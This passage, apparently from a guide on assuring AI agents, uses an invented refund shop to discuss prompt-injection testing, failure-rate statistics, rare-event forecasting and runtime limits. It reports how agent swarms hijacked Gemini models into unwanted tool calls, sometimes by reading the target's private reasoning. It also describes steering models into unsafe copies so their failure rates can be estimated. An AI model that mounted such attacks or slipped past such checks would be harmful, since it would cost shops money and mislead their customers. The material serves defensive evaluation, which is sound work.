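By autumn 2026, the newest models also resisted nearly all existing attacks written by people. Gray Swan, an AI security company, runs a public arena where people compete to hijack agents. Recent Gemini models and some Claude models fall for fewer than 1% of the attacks reused from it. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, a Google DeepMind report, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) asked whether this meant prompt injection was solved.

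The test has 100 scenarios. In each one, the agent works on a user's request, and the reply to its last tool call contains text from the attacker. The attacker wants the agent to make one particular call to an unrelated tool. For example, the user is booking a tutor and the attacker wants the agent to record a set of blood pressure readings. The attack counts as a success only if the agent calls the tool the attacker chose, with almost exactly the values the attacker wanted.

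The attacker is a group of 16 AI agents in eight teams. Each agent gets 20 tries per scenario, for a total of 320. The agents post notes for one another and can look up the best attempts so far, and each team starts with a general strategy from a shared collection. The table shows how many of the 100 scenarios the group succeeded in. The first four columns of results count only the first 150 tries.

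| Model under attack | Attacker: Gemini 3.6 Flash | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Gemini 4 Argon | Gemini 4 Argon, 320 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83 | 87 | 89 | 97 | 99 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24 | 23 | 27 | 66 | 90 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0 | 0 | 0 | 13 | 34 |
| Kimi K3 | 91 | 91 | 93 | 95 | 99 |

Newer Gemini models resist attacks much better than older ones. But the strongest attacker, Gemini 4 Argon, succeeded against every model, including itself. It was quicker than the other attackers to focus its agents on a promising idea, and better at making the unwanted call look like a necessary part of the user's task.

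Two side experiments suggest that a description of an attacker should include whether it can read the target's private reasoning and whether it can reuse strategies from earlier attacks. When the swarm running Gemini 3.8 Flash could read Gemini 4 Argon's private reasoning, it succeeded in 8 of 150 tries, compared with none when it could not. When the swarm running Gemini 4 Argon could save strategies that had worked on earlier scenarios, it beat Gemini 3.8 Flash in 95 scenarios, compared with 65 when it started without strategies and saved none.

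There are two reasons to discount these figures. First, Kurakin and colleagues switched off the protections that Google runs around its models. In a separate test with those protections on, a weaker attacker with 25 tries succeeded in 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios against Gemini 3.6 Flash. Second, the goals in the main test were harmless, so a model had no reason to refuse them on safety grounds. The researchers chose such goals to measure whether a model can tell its user's instructions from a stranger's, separately from whether it recognises a crime.

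The second discount doesn't apply to the refund shop. An agent that would refuse to delete a customer's files would still issue a refund, because it does that thousands of times a day. The harmless goals are therefore the better model of its situation.

### What the developers publish

Developers now report prompt-injection results in *system cards*, the safety documents they publish with new models. The results below come from different tests, so readers can't use them to rank the models.

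| Model | Test | Attempts allowed | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | OpenAI's automated attacker | Rate per single attempt | 0.21% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan's arena | 15 per scenario | 8.5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Gray Swan's public tracker | 15 | 2.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | Adaptive attacks on coding tasks | 200 per scenario | 0.41% |
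| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Agent operating a screen, no added safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same | 200 | 78.6% |

The first two rows come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and describe one model. The first row gives the rate per attempt, which measures how often a single hostile message works. The second is closer to what a persistent attacker faces, because a small chance per attempt adds up over many attempts. GPT-6 Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 27.0% on the same 15-attempt test, so the improvement is large. But the 15 attempts are still fixed attacks. They are drawn from a curated collection of 1,810 attacks from competitions earlier in the year, and nobody revises them after seeing how GPT-6 Astra reacts.

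OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker that learns, through training, to find such weaknesses. OpenAI built it partly because its latest models had already saturated the usual robustness tests. OpenAI also uses the attacker to train the models it tests, so the 0.21% may make them look more robust than they are, because a model should do well against the kind of attacker it trained against.

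The Gemini figure comes from Gray Swan, which funds its public evaluations itself. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Anthropic's models came close behind, and that attacks succeeded 94.3% of the time against the weakest model listed, an open one from Nvidia.

Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy's analysis of the Claude Fable 5 system card, gives 2.09% as the comparable figure for the earlier Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on a later card, reports that resistance has improved again. The Opus 4.6 rows show how much attackers' success depends on the model's access. According to VentureBeat, attackers failed in all 200 attempts against that model in a restricted coding environment. When it worked through a graphical interface, they succeeded most of the time, and they still succeeded 57.1% of the time with added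 safeguards.

A summary sentence in a system card can hide such differences. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5, the sister model of Fable 5, achieved the best result yet on a Gray Swan benchmark for prompt injection. The same card placed it between two earlier models on tests of coding and computer use. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, criticizes the card for reporting weaker resistance to injection quietly, under a reassuring headline, and finds similar regressions in OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5. Both accounts can be true, since a model may improve on one test and get worse on another. The most relevant result for a shop is the one for an agent like its own, but none of these tests covers refunds.

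### What an unsuccessful attack proves

A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a set of failed attacks is much weaker evidence of safety than a fault test of the same size with no failures. The 391 false reports in the shop's fault test were copies of an event that will happen again in the same form, so the share that led to failures is an estimate of how often that event will cause one. Failed attacks cover only what one attacker thought to try, and the next attacker will think of something else. Nasr and colleagues conclude that a test can never prove a defence robust, and that testers can at most try hard to break it and fail.

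The swarm results show how misleading this can be. Three attackers in a row, each with 150 tries per scenario, failed in all 100 scenarios against Gemini 4 Argon. A tester who stopped there would have had 300 results with no successful attack. The fourth attacker succeeded in 13 scenarios, and in 34 when it had 320 tries.

An attacker may also fail because it is weak. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* notes that weak attacks reveal little about how susceptible a system is. Testers can check an attacker's strength by first running it against something it should beat, such as an older model or the same agent with its defences off. The three Gemini Flash attackers each beat Gemini 3.6 Flash in more than 80 scenarios, so their failure against Gemini 4 Argon is some evidence that Argon is harder to attack.

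Test attacks need to be varied as well as strong. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment by researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology. They used two automated attack tools to produce training material for a small model. One tool found 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. The researchers trained one copy of the model on each collection, then tested both copies against new attacks. These succeeded in as many as 19 of 40 tasks against the copy trained on the larger collection, and in as many as 11 against the other. The same pattern appeared in three of their four set-ups. They think the tools keep rewording a trick once it works, so thousands of successful attacks may use only a handful of techniques. A report that an agent "survived 10,000 attacks" may likewise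 cover only a few techniques, so the shop should ask how many different kinds of attack there were.

A comparison can also overstate how much adapting helps attackers. He, Wang and colleagues compared seven defences on one small model and found that the strongest attack succeeded 21.7% of the time on average when the attacks were fixed and 41.8% when they adapted. But the fixed attacks ran on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on 40 that the researchers had picked for being vulnerable, so some of the increase comes from the choice of cases. Their own defence trains a model to check that each action serves the user's request before taking it. It kept the success rate of each of six adaptive attacks below 10%. That is a good result against strong attacks, but a stronger attacker may still beat it.

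A pass shows that an attacker with the stated access, knowledge, feedback, attempts and help failed to get through in the scenarios tested. That is enough to rule out the attacks that need the least effort and resources, which are probably the ones a small shop will meet most often. If the same attacker tests two versions of the agent, the shop can also compare them fairly and notice when an update makes the agent more vulnerable. Google DeepMind (2025) similarly aims to make attacks more difficult and increase the resources they require, since no model is completely immune.

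The test must also include honest customers, because an agent can resist every attack by refusing to act on anything it reads. In the experiment that Help Net Security describes, a classifier called PromptGuard blocked slightly more attacks of one kind than the researchers' own defence, but the agent it protected completed the user's real task only 16.19% of the time. In the study by Ma and colleagues, PIGuard reduced DeepSeek V4 Pro's success on ordinary tasks, with no attack present, from 89.5% to 54.4%. The shop can detect this problem with its limit on hand-overs to clerks, provided it applies the limit with all the defences switched on.

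### The attacker in the refund requirement

The shop can now replace "a forged approval from a manager" with a description of who might send one. As before, the entries are invented.

| Entry | The shop's attacker |
|---|---|
| Access | Writes the customer's messages and the delivery note on the order. Cannot edit the agent's instructions, the policy or the ledger |
| Knowledge | Has read the refund policy and a full description of the defences, but has no passwords |
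| Feedback | Sees the agent's replies and whether money arrives, but not the agent's reasoning |
| Attempts | 150 per scenario |
| Help | The most capable AI model on public sale on the test date, working as a group of agents that save what succeeds, and two people for a week |
| Goal | Any refund above what the ledger shows the customer is owed |
| Check on the attacker | It must first succeed against the same agent with its defences off |
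| Passing result | No wrongful refund in 100 scenarios, with ordinary requests still within the limit on hand-overs |

The number of attempts in a test should be based on a limit the shop controls. If its software locks an account after five refused refunds, an attacker with 30 accounts gets 150 tries. Without a lock, the shop has no basis for choosing 150 over 15,000. Even with a lock, anyone can rent the same AI model, build an imitation of the refund agent and practise on it without limit, and the shop sees only the final message. Kurakin and colleagues note that attacks developed against one model often carry over reasonably well to others.

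An agent passes only if no attack succeeds. This is stricter than the 1 in 100 allowed for false reports, because an attacker will reuse any scenario that works. As with the cap on extra payments, software outside the model also has to enforce this limit.

The "Help" entry goes out of date fastest. When the swarm's model changed from Gemini 3.8 Flash to Gemini 4 Argon and nothing else changed, its successes against one target rose from 27 to 66. The shop's attacker improves when a more capable model goes on sale, so the shop's old pass was against a weaker attacker than the customers it will face.

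## Calculating what the test results prove

Suppose the refund agent handles 300 false reports in the shop's test system and never pays twice. Its failure rate could still be above zero. An agent that pays twice on 1 in 1,000 false reports would handle 300 of them without a double payment about 74% of the time. But the shop can calculate the highest failure rate that is reasonably consistent with the result.

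### The bound after a clean test

Call the probability of a double payment in one false report *p*. If the runs are independent, the probability that all *n* of them pass is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The higher *p* is, the less likely a clean test becomes. The bound is the value of *p* at which a clean test would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 300 runs, the formula gives a bound of 0.99%. Testers usually approximate it as 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For a bound of 1%, 299 runs without a failure are enough.

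The 95% confidence describes the test, not the agent. An agent that pays twice in 1 of 100 false reports has a 5% chance of passing 300 runs by luck. If the shop reran the whole test after each failure and kept the first clean result, that agent would have a 22% chance of passing within five attempts. The shop therefore has to report every attempt.

A long case list creates a similar problem. The shop's table has eleven cases, and if each bound has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong can reach 43%. To keep that chance below 5%, the shop needs 537 clean runs per case instead of 299.

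At ten false reports a day, a failure rate of up to 1% means an average of at most one double payment every ten days, which costs at most $50 a day. If the shop wants a limit of 1 in 10,000, it needs about 30,000 clean runs. That many false reports would take more than eight years to occur naturally. In the test system, at one minute per run, 21 copies of the agent could finish the runs in a day.

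The same arithmetic applies to ordinary requests. Three days of normal work produce 30,000 of them. If none ends in a wrong payment, the bound is again 1 in 10,000, but at 10,000 requests a day that still allows an average of one wrong payment a day. Because ordinary requests are so frequent, a record with no failures on them can leave more room for loss than the same record on rare events.

### When some runs fail

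A test with failures also gives a bound. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, compare their own method for certifying controllers, such as a car's cruise control, with the standard calculation, called *binomial tail inversion*. It finds the highest failure rate *e* at which a result with *k* or fewer failures in *n* runs would still happen at least 5% of the time. The probability of such a result is

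the sum, for *j* from 0 to *k*, of C(*n*, *j*) × *e*^*j* × (1 − *e*)^(*n* − *j*)

where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose which *j* of the *n* runs fail. With no failures, only the first term remains and the formula reduces to the one for a clean test.

In the invented test report, the agent paid twice in 3 of 391 runs with a false report, a rate of 0.77%. That is below the shop's limit of 1%, but the shop requires 95% confidence, and the upper bound at that confidence is 2.0%, so the agent has not met the requirement. With three failures, the shop would have needed 773 runs to meet it.

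The shop has to choose the size of the test beforehand, and a small test is hard on good agents:

| Failures allowed | Runs needed for a 1% bound | Chance of passing for an agent that fails 1 in 200 | Chance of passing for an agent that fails 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% | 92% |
| 3 | 773 | 46% | 99% |
| 5 | 1,049 | 57% | over 99% |

An agent that fails half as often as the limit allows still has a 78% chance of failing the shortest test. If the shop expects its agent to be only a little better than the limit, it should plan for a longer test. It can't start with 299 runs, see one failure and then decide to continue to 473, because the 5% chance of error assumes that the plan was fixed before testing began.

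After a failure, the shop will probably repair the agent rather than test it for longer. The repaired agent is a new version and may have a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a bad repair can make software worse by any amount. They see no way to gain confidence in a repair except to run the software for a long time without a failure caused by that repair. The shop should therefore restart its test count from zero.

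### When runs share a cause

The formulas assume that each run is an independent draw. Suppose the shop picks ten orders and runs each 30 times. If the agent's behaviour depends mostly on the order, perhaps because it skips the ledger check on small refunds, the repeats add almost no information. The shop then has ten independent results instead of 300, and the bound is 26% instead of 1%. Running 300 different orders once each avoids this. Repeats are useful for finding out why a particular order goes wrong.

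Runs can also share a condition that nobody recorded. If the shop does all 300 runs on one quiet afternoon when the ledger is fast, it has sampled only that afternoon's conditions. A slow ledger on a busy day could still cause a series of double payments.

The assumption matters even more when harm takes several steps. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that can do something dangerous only by completing four steps in order. Testers start the agent ten times at each step, and all 40 attempts fail. The developer wants 97.5% confidence that the agent has at most a 1% chance of ever completing the task. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the test results meet that target for a deployment of up to 169 attempts, each a single try at one step. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, they meet it for only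 10.

The test results don't rule out a success rate of about 8.8% on each step. At that rate, an agent that has to succeed four times in a row does so from about one in 16,600 starting points. Its 169 attempts contain 166 possible starting points, so its overall chance of success is about 1%. An agent that keeps its progress needs only four successes anywhere among its attempts. Similarly, a dishonest customer at the refund shop may have to get past an identity check and then an eligibility check. If the agent remembers that the customer passed the identity check, the customer can retry the eligibility check repeatedly.

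Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues also show how a shared cause can make the calculation wrong. Suppose some hidden condition, present in 1% of sessions, makes every step succeed. Testers who start a new session for each try would measure a 1% success rate on every step. For a two-step task, they would predict a rate of 1 in 10,000, but the true rate is 1 in 100. The method is valid only if the success rate at each step stays below the tested rate whatever has happened earlier in the session, and testers can't confirm that from the test itself.

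### When the test mix differs from use

Testers often want more of the hard cases than everyday use would supply. Suppose the ledger is slow in 5% of the shop's false reports, but the shop makes it slow in half of its 1,000 test runs. The agent pays twice in 10 of the 500 runs with a slow ledger and in none of the others. The raw rate of 1% overstates the problem. The shop can correct it by giving each run a weight, equal to the share of that kind of run in use divided by its share in the test:

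- a run with a slow ledger weighs 0.05 ÷ 0.5 = 0.1;
- a run with a fast ledger weighs 0.95 ÷ 0.5 = 1.9.

The ten failures then count as one, and the estimated rate in use is 1 in 1,000.

This is an estimate and not yet a bound. The binomial formula no longer works, because the weighted results aren't simply 0 or 1. Dietrich and colleagues derive a bound for weighted results that holds for any number of runs *N*:

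average + √(2*V* ln(2/*β*) ÷ *N*) + 7*W* ln(2/*β*) ÷ (3(*N* − 1))

Here *V* is the variance of the weighted results, *W* is the largest possible weight and *β* is the accepted chance of error, 0.05. For the shop, the three terms are 0.10%, 0.09% and 1.64%, a total of 1.8%. The last term is by far the largest because the test is small, and it shrinks as the test grows. In a cruise-control simulation, the weighted bound approached the true failure rate faster than the ordinary one because testing could concentrate on the conditions that lead to crashes.

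With only two groups, the shop can get a tighter bound by bounding each one separately at 97.5% confidence. The fast-ledger runs give a bound of 0.74% and the slow-ledger runs 3.65%. Weighted by each group's share in use, these give an overall bound of about 0.9% with at least 95% confidence, so the agent passes.

This calculation requires the shop to know the shares. If the slow ledger occurs in 30% of false reports, the same test results give a bound of 1.6%, and the agent fails. Littlewood and Strigini observe that the same program can be far more reliable for one user than for another, and in 1993 they knew of no way to convert a result from one environment to another. The shop can at least report the results for each group separately, so that anyone can recalculate the total when the shares change.

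### Why testing cannot reach very low rates

Builders of aircraft controls need failure rates far below 1 in 10,000. Two papers from 1993 explain why testing alone can't demonstrate them.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) consider a system with a 1 in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Its average time to failure is about 10 billion hours. Testers running one copy would wait 1.14 million years on average to see one failure. With 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years, and one failure is not enough for a good estimate.

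Littlewood and Strigini reach the same conclusion by asking what a tester should believe after a clean test. If the tester starts with no information about the failure rate and sees no failure in a period *t*, there is an even chance of a failure within the next period *t*. A tester with no other evidence who wants even odds of a billion hours without failure must therefore first observe a billion hours without failure. The same reasoning applies to a count of runs. The shop's 300 clean runs match the number of false reports it receives in a month, so if it knows nothing else about its agent, it should expect an even chance of a double payment in the first month.

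Testers have three ways of trying to get round this, and each has a limit.

Fixing bugs and projecting the resulting improvement in reliability has diminishing returns, because testers find the frequent faults first. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from testing a command and control system, the estimated average time to the next failure rose from 289 time units at the 40th failure to 1,054 at the 130th. Reliability improved less than fourfold while total testing time grew almost twelvefold. Butler and Finelli applied such a projection to one of six experimental programs and calculated that it would have to lose 23 bugs to reach the aircraft standard, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

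Prior evidence, such as a company's record with similar software, helps if it is good. But Littlewood and Strigini show that someone who needs to conclude that software has an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, and will test it for only 1,000 hours, must more or less believe that conclusion before the test begins. They found no development method with a record good enough to justify that belief.

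Redundancy seems the most promising approach, but testing can't show that redundant programs fail independently at low rates. If three separately written programs vote on every output, each fails once in a million runs, and their failures are independent, two of them should fail together about three times in a trillion runs. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same hard inputs. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson that Butler and Finelli describe, 27 versions of one program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence predicts. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, so independence predicts that two fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually fail together once in 10 million hours, 100 years of testing would most likely show no joint failure, and the testers would wrongly conclude that the versions were independent.

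The shop would have the same problem if it added a second AI model to review each refund. Suppose the agent fails on 1 false report in 100 and the reviewer misses 1 bad refund in 100. Multiplying these rates to get 1 in 10,000 assumes that the two models fail independently, but both may trust the same false error message. Without that assumption, the shop needs about 30,000 clean runs of the two together to show a rate of 1 in 10,000, the same number as for a single agent.

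The 1993 argument applies less strongly to the refund agent than to an aircraft. Butler and Finelli note that testing can show very low failure rates for a system that is used rarely but runs quickly in a test. At a tenth of a second per test, showing that a system meets the aircraft standard takes 1.14 million years if it handles ten inputs a second, but only 16 days if it handles one a month. They set the rarely used systems aside because few real-time systems work that way. False reports reach the refund agent at a rate closer to one a month than to ten a second. To show at most one double payment in ten years, the shop needs about 110,000 clean runs, which 100 copies of the agent could finish in under a day. To show a rate of 1 in a billion, it would need 3 billion runs, which would take those 100 copies about 57 years.

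### Extrapolating from the worst test inputs

A test may provide more information than the number of failures. An agent can refund two orders correctly even though it had a 1 in 50 chance of paying twice on one and a 1 in a million chance on the other. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use these probabilities to forecast failures that a test was too small to show.

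The method has five steps:

1. For each test query, measure *p*, the probability that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour.
2. Convert each *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores, and for each one note what share of the test queries score at least that high.
4. Fit a straight line through these ten points, with the score on one axis and the logarithm of the share on the other: log(share) = *a* × score + *b*.
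5. To forecast the worst of *n* queries, set the share to 1/*n*, read the score off the line, and convert it back into a probability.

The double logarithm comes from *extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, the logarithm of the share of values above a high threshold falls in a straight line as the threshold rises, given a suitable score. Jones and colleagues assume that their scores follow this pattern and then check the forecasts.

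For example, suppose that 1 order in 100 gives the agent at least a 0.01% chance of paying twice, and 1 in 1,000 gives it at least a 0.1% chance. On the line, each tenfold step to rarer orders multiplies −log *p* by three quarters. The forecast is therefore a 0.56% chance for the worst order in 10,000 and a 2.1% chance for the worst in 100,000, although no test order had a chance near 2%.

Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, asking how to make it. They forecast how bad the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 queries would be from samples of 100, 500 or 1,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.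 Underestimates are the dangerous errors because they make a model look safer than it is. Some forecasts missed by much more than a factor of ten, and the average error over all the settings was a factor of about 50.

In most of these experiments, *p* was the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which testers can read directly from the model's calculations. This takes little compute, but it excludes every other wording of the same instructions. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled answers repeatedly and checked them for a keyword. The forecast then correctly predicted, 75% of the time, when the worst query would succeed on more than half of its tries.

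Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found worse results on real conversations. They took user prompts labeled "toxic" and measured the probability that the model's reply began with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, and in one example with a small model it was too low by a factor of about 60.

They identify two assumptions that can fail. First, the scores may not follow a straight line beyond the test, so the worst inputs may be worse than the line predicts. Second, the test may contain no example of some rare and risky kind of input. Suppose 1 false report in 50,000 involves an order paid in two currencies, and the agent nearly always pays twice on those. A test with 1,000 orders would probably include none of them, and the line would describe only the ordinary orders, however it was fitted.

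Schwarzer and Niekum propose retraining the model until the forecast becomes accurate, with a safeguard against making the model riskier. In a game where a model has to keep a password secret, this cut the forecast's average squared error by a factor of about 60. But the largest language models whose forecasts they improved had 8 billion parameters, and a shop that rents its model can't retrain it in this way.

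### Sampling from a model altered to fail

Extrapolation requires the value of *p* for each input, and small values take many runs to measure. If the agent makes a duplicate payment on a particular order once in 10,000 runs, testers need tens of thousands of runs on that order to estimate the rate well. *Importance sampling* reduces the number of runs needed. Testers build an altered copy of the model that fails often, count its failures, and weight each one by the original model's probability of producing that output divided by the altered copy's.

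Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimate the probability of a harmful answer to one query as

(1/*k*) × the sum, over *k* sampled answers, of [*P*(answer) ÷ *Q*(answer)] × *h*(answer)

*P* is the probability of that exact answer under the original model, and *Q* is its probability under the altered copy. *h* is 1 if a judge finds the answer harmful and 0 otherwise. Suppose the altered copy gives a harmful answer in 200 of 500 tries, and the original model is 4,000 times less likely to give each of those answers. The estimate is 200 ÷ 4,000 ÷ 500, or 1 in 10,000. The shop made the same correction for its slow ledger, but applied it to the model's inputs instead of its outputs.

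To make the copy unsafe, the researchers compared the model's internal activity on safe and unsafe examples and added the difference while the model was writing. They also mixed in some of the original model's behaviour, so that the copy could still produce any answer that the original could. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

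The same study shows how much a single try per query can miss. The researchers gave five openly available models 313 harmful requests, with no tricks to get round the models' safety training. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, answered 1.6% of them harmfully when it chose its most likely next word at every step. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. For the safest of the five models, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. These figures are consistent with the 3/*n* bound, which limits the average rate over all runs, because a low average can be spread over a large share of the inputs.

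Rewording a request can also greatly change the chance of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues used another model to write 25 paraphrases of each request, without trying to trick the target model. One question about spreading xenophobic attitudes had a 1 in 5,000 chance of getting a harmful answer from Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, while one of its paraphrases had a 45% chance. A measurement on one wording is therefore a poor guide to the risk from the next customer, who will word the request differently.

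The method requires access to the model's parameters to build the altered copy, and the AI judge that decides what counts as harmful can make mistakes. The experiments covered only single answers from models that don't reason at length before replying, whereas an agent takes many steps. At each step, the altered copy behaves slightly differently from the original, and the sample weights that correct for these differences multiply. After a long run, a few samples can have huge weights and the rest almost none, which makes the estimate unreliable.

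In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimated the probabilities of even rarer events by changing the model's weights through training instead of steering its activity. They tested the method on more than 300 events with probabilities as low as one in a billion, for which they had separate reference values. For events rarer than 1 in 10 million, in their most easily checked setting, it was more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even with training included. It also needed no examples of the failure to start from. However, the models were small, with at most 2.6 billion parameters, and most of the estimates were for simple properties of text, such as whether certain words appeared.

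Yang and colleagues warn that an altered copy may learn one way to fail and rarely produce the others. If the original model usually fails in one of those other ways, most estimates of its failure rate will be far too low, making the model look safe. In the shop's case, an altered agent might always pay twice because it ignores the ledger, while the real agent more often misreads it. The shop can look for this error by building several altered copies in different ways and comparing the results.

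Both methods assume that people will use the system much as the testers did. Jones and colleagues drew their test queries and their "deployment" queries from the same source, and their simulated attackers did not adapt. Importance sampling estimates the risk of an input that the testers already have. Neither method accounts for a customer who searches for the worst input, and once someone finds a 1 in a million message, it can become one that many people send. Most shops can't use importance sampling at all, because the companies that sell access to the strongest models don't share the weights. These shops' main tool is still counting failures in ordinary runs.

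### Why a failure rate does not limit the loss

Engineers usually define risk as the severity of a harm multiplied by its frequency. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) add in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that a bound on frequency limits the risk only if the severity is fixed. The shop's figure of $50 a day depended on the assumption that each failure costs at most $500.

Without that assumption, the same test proves much less. If a failure can cost up to *M* and the failure rate is at most *p*, the average loss per false report is at most *p* × *M*. With the 1% bound from the 300 clean runs, ten false reports a day and a worst loss of $500, the average loss is at most $50 a day. If the agent could get into a loop and pay out $1 million before anyone noticed, the same runs would only limit the average loss to $100,000 a day.

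The real average may be far below that limit, but the shop can't learn it from a few observed failures. Suppose the agent fails on 1 false report in 100. In 999 of 1,000 failures, it makes one extra payment and loses $500. In the remaining one, it retries all night and loses $1 million. The ordinary failures cost the shop about $50 a day on average. The all-night loop happens about once in 27 years but adds an average of $100 a day, which is two thirds of the expected loss. A test with 300 false reports has a 0.3% chance of triggering it. If 1,000 shops used the same agent, a $1 million loss would occur at one shop or another about every ten days.

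Statisticians call losses *heavy-tailed* when the rare large ones make up much of the total. In extreme cases there is no finite average to estimate. Suppose the chance that a failure costs more than *x* dollars is 500/*x*, for any *x* above 500. Half of the failures then cost more than $1,000, one in ten more than $5,000, and one in 1,000 more than $500,000. Losses between $500 and $5,000 add about $1,150 to the average, and so does each tenfold range above that, so the average grows without limit. If a shop averaged its first 20 losses, later losses would keep pushing that figure up.

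A bound on the failure rate limits the average loss only if the loss from each failure is also limited. The shop's requirement caps extra payments, which keeps the loss on any order to $500. With that cap, the 1% bound limits the average loss to $50 a day. The loss on a single day can be much larger. If a slow ledger makes the agent pay twice on all ten of that day's false reports, the shop loses $5,000.

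## Limiting damage where tests cannot prove enough

The cap on extra payments is a runtime limit, so it holds however the agent behaves. The shop can use similar limits to guard against losses that must never happen and customers who keep rewriting a hostile message until it works, because trials can't rule out either.

### What the claim rests on

The claim "this agent never pays a refund twice" depends on a model whose behaviour varies from run to run, and 299 trials without a double payment support only an upper limit of 1 in 100 on the failure rate. If the payment service refuses any refund on an order that already has one, whichever program requests it, the claim depends instead on a few lines of ordinary code. If the service also refuses amounts above $500, its answer depends only on the amount and whether the order already has a refund. A tester can try every amount from one cent to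 $1,000, with and without an earlier refund, in 200,000 quick tests, and the same input will get the same answer each time.

Security engineers call such a checkpoint a *reference monitor*. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) list three requirements for one, taken from a 1972 study for the US Air Force. Every action must pass through the monitor, it must be tamper-proof, and it must be small enough to verify. A second AI model that reviews refunds does not qualify because it is too large to verify.

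A limit outside the model should also keep working when the model changes. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) describes this as the approach's main attraction, because builders can retrain or replace the model without repeating the safety argument. It also warns that a widely used way of certifying such checkpoints loses this advantage. The shop would lose it by relying on something it had measured with the old model. If its clerks can handle 500 tickets a day and the old agent sent them 200, a new agent that sends 1,000 will overwhelm them, even though the payment limits still hold.

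### The refund agent's limits

In the invented example, the payment service accepts only one refund per order and requires a clerk's approval for any refund above $500.

When the tool falsely reports a failure and the agent tries again, the service finds the first refund in its records and rejects the second. The shop pays nothing extra, however many times the agent retries. Because the service records whether the first call paid, the shop can lower its allowance of one extra payment to zero. The shop still has to test the false report, because an agent whose retry is rejected may tell the customer that no money is coming.

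The $500 rule depends on a clerk's judgement. Narisetty and colleagues point out that attackers can target the person who approves requests, and that people who approve requests all day stop checking them. The shop has an advantage because none of its legitimate refunds exceeds $500, so a request for approval is a sign that something is wrong.

Neither rule stops a wrong refund within the cap, including one that a customer gets by reusing wording that worked for somebody else. If the agent wrongly refunded $500 on all 10,000 requests, the shop would lose $5 million in a day. The service can also refuse any refund above what the customer paid according to the ledger, and stop issuing refunds once they reach a daily cap. If refunds average $40, they total $400,000 on an ordinary day, and a daily cap of $500,000 would cut the largest possible daily loss to a tenth. But if refunds reached the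 daily cap in a busy week after Christmas, honest customers would have to wait until somebody raised it.

| Harm | Limit | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Two refunds on one order | The service refuses the second | Nothing, if the service works |
| A refund above $500 | A clerk must approve it | The clerk makes a mistake |
| A refund above the price paid | The service checks the ledger | The ledger is wrong |
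| Many wrong refunds in a day | Daily cap | Up to $500,000 |
| A refund that the customer isn't owed | None | Up to the price paid, on each order |
| An approved refund that never goes out | None | The customer waits until somebody notices |
| A false statement or a leaked address | None | No fixed maximum |

For the last three rows, the shop still depends on trials and on attackers who adapt. The harm in the last row is especially hard to limit because a rule about payments does not prevent a harmful sentence. Narisetty and colleagues note that this kind of defence does not cover such harms.

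Some harms become smaller if the shop can undo them. A bank transfer is hard to recover, so the shop could hold each refund for 24 hours before sending it and have a program compare the held refunds with the ledger overnight. A coding agent that deletes a database does far less damage if the command only hides the data for 30 days and the agent cannot erase it. Delay helps only when a person or program can spot the mistake in time, and a forged approval that looks genuine at first will probably still look genuine a day later.

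### Permissions that fit the task

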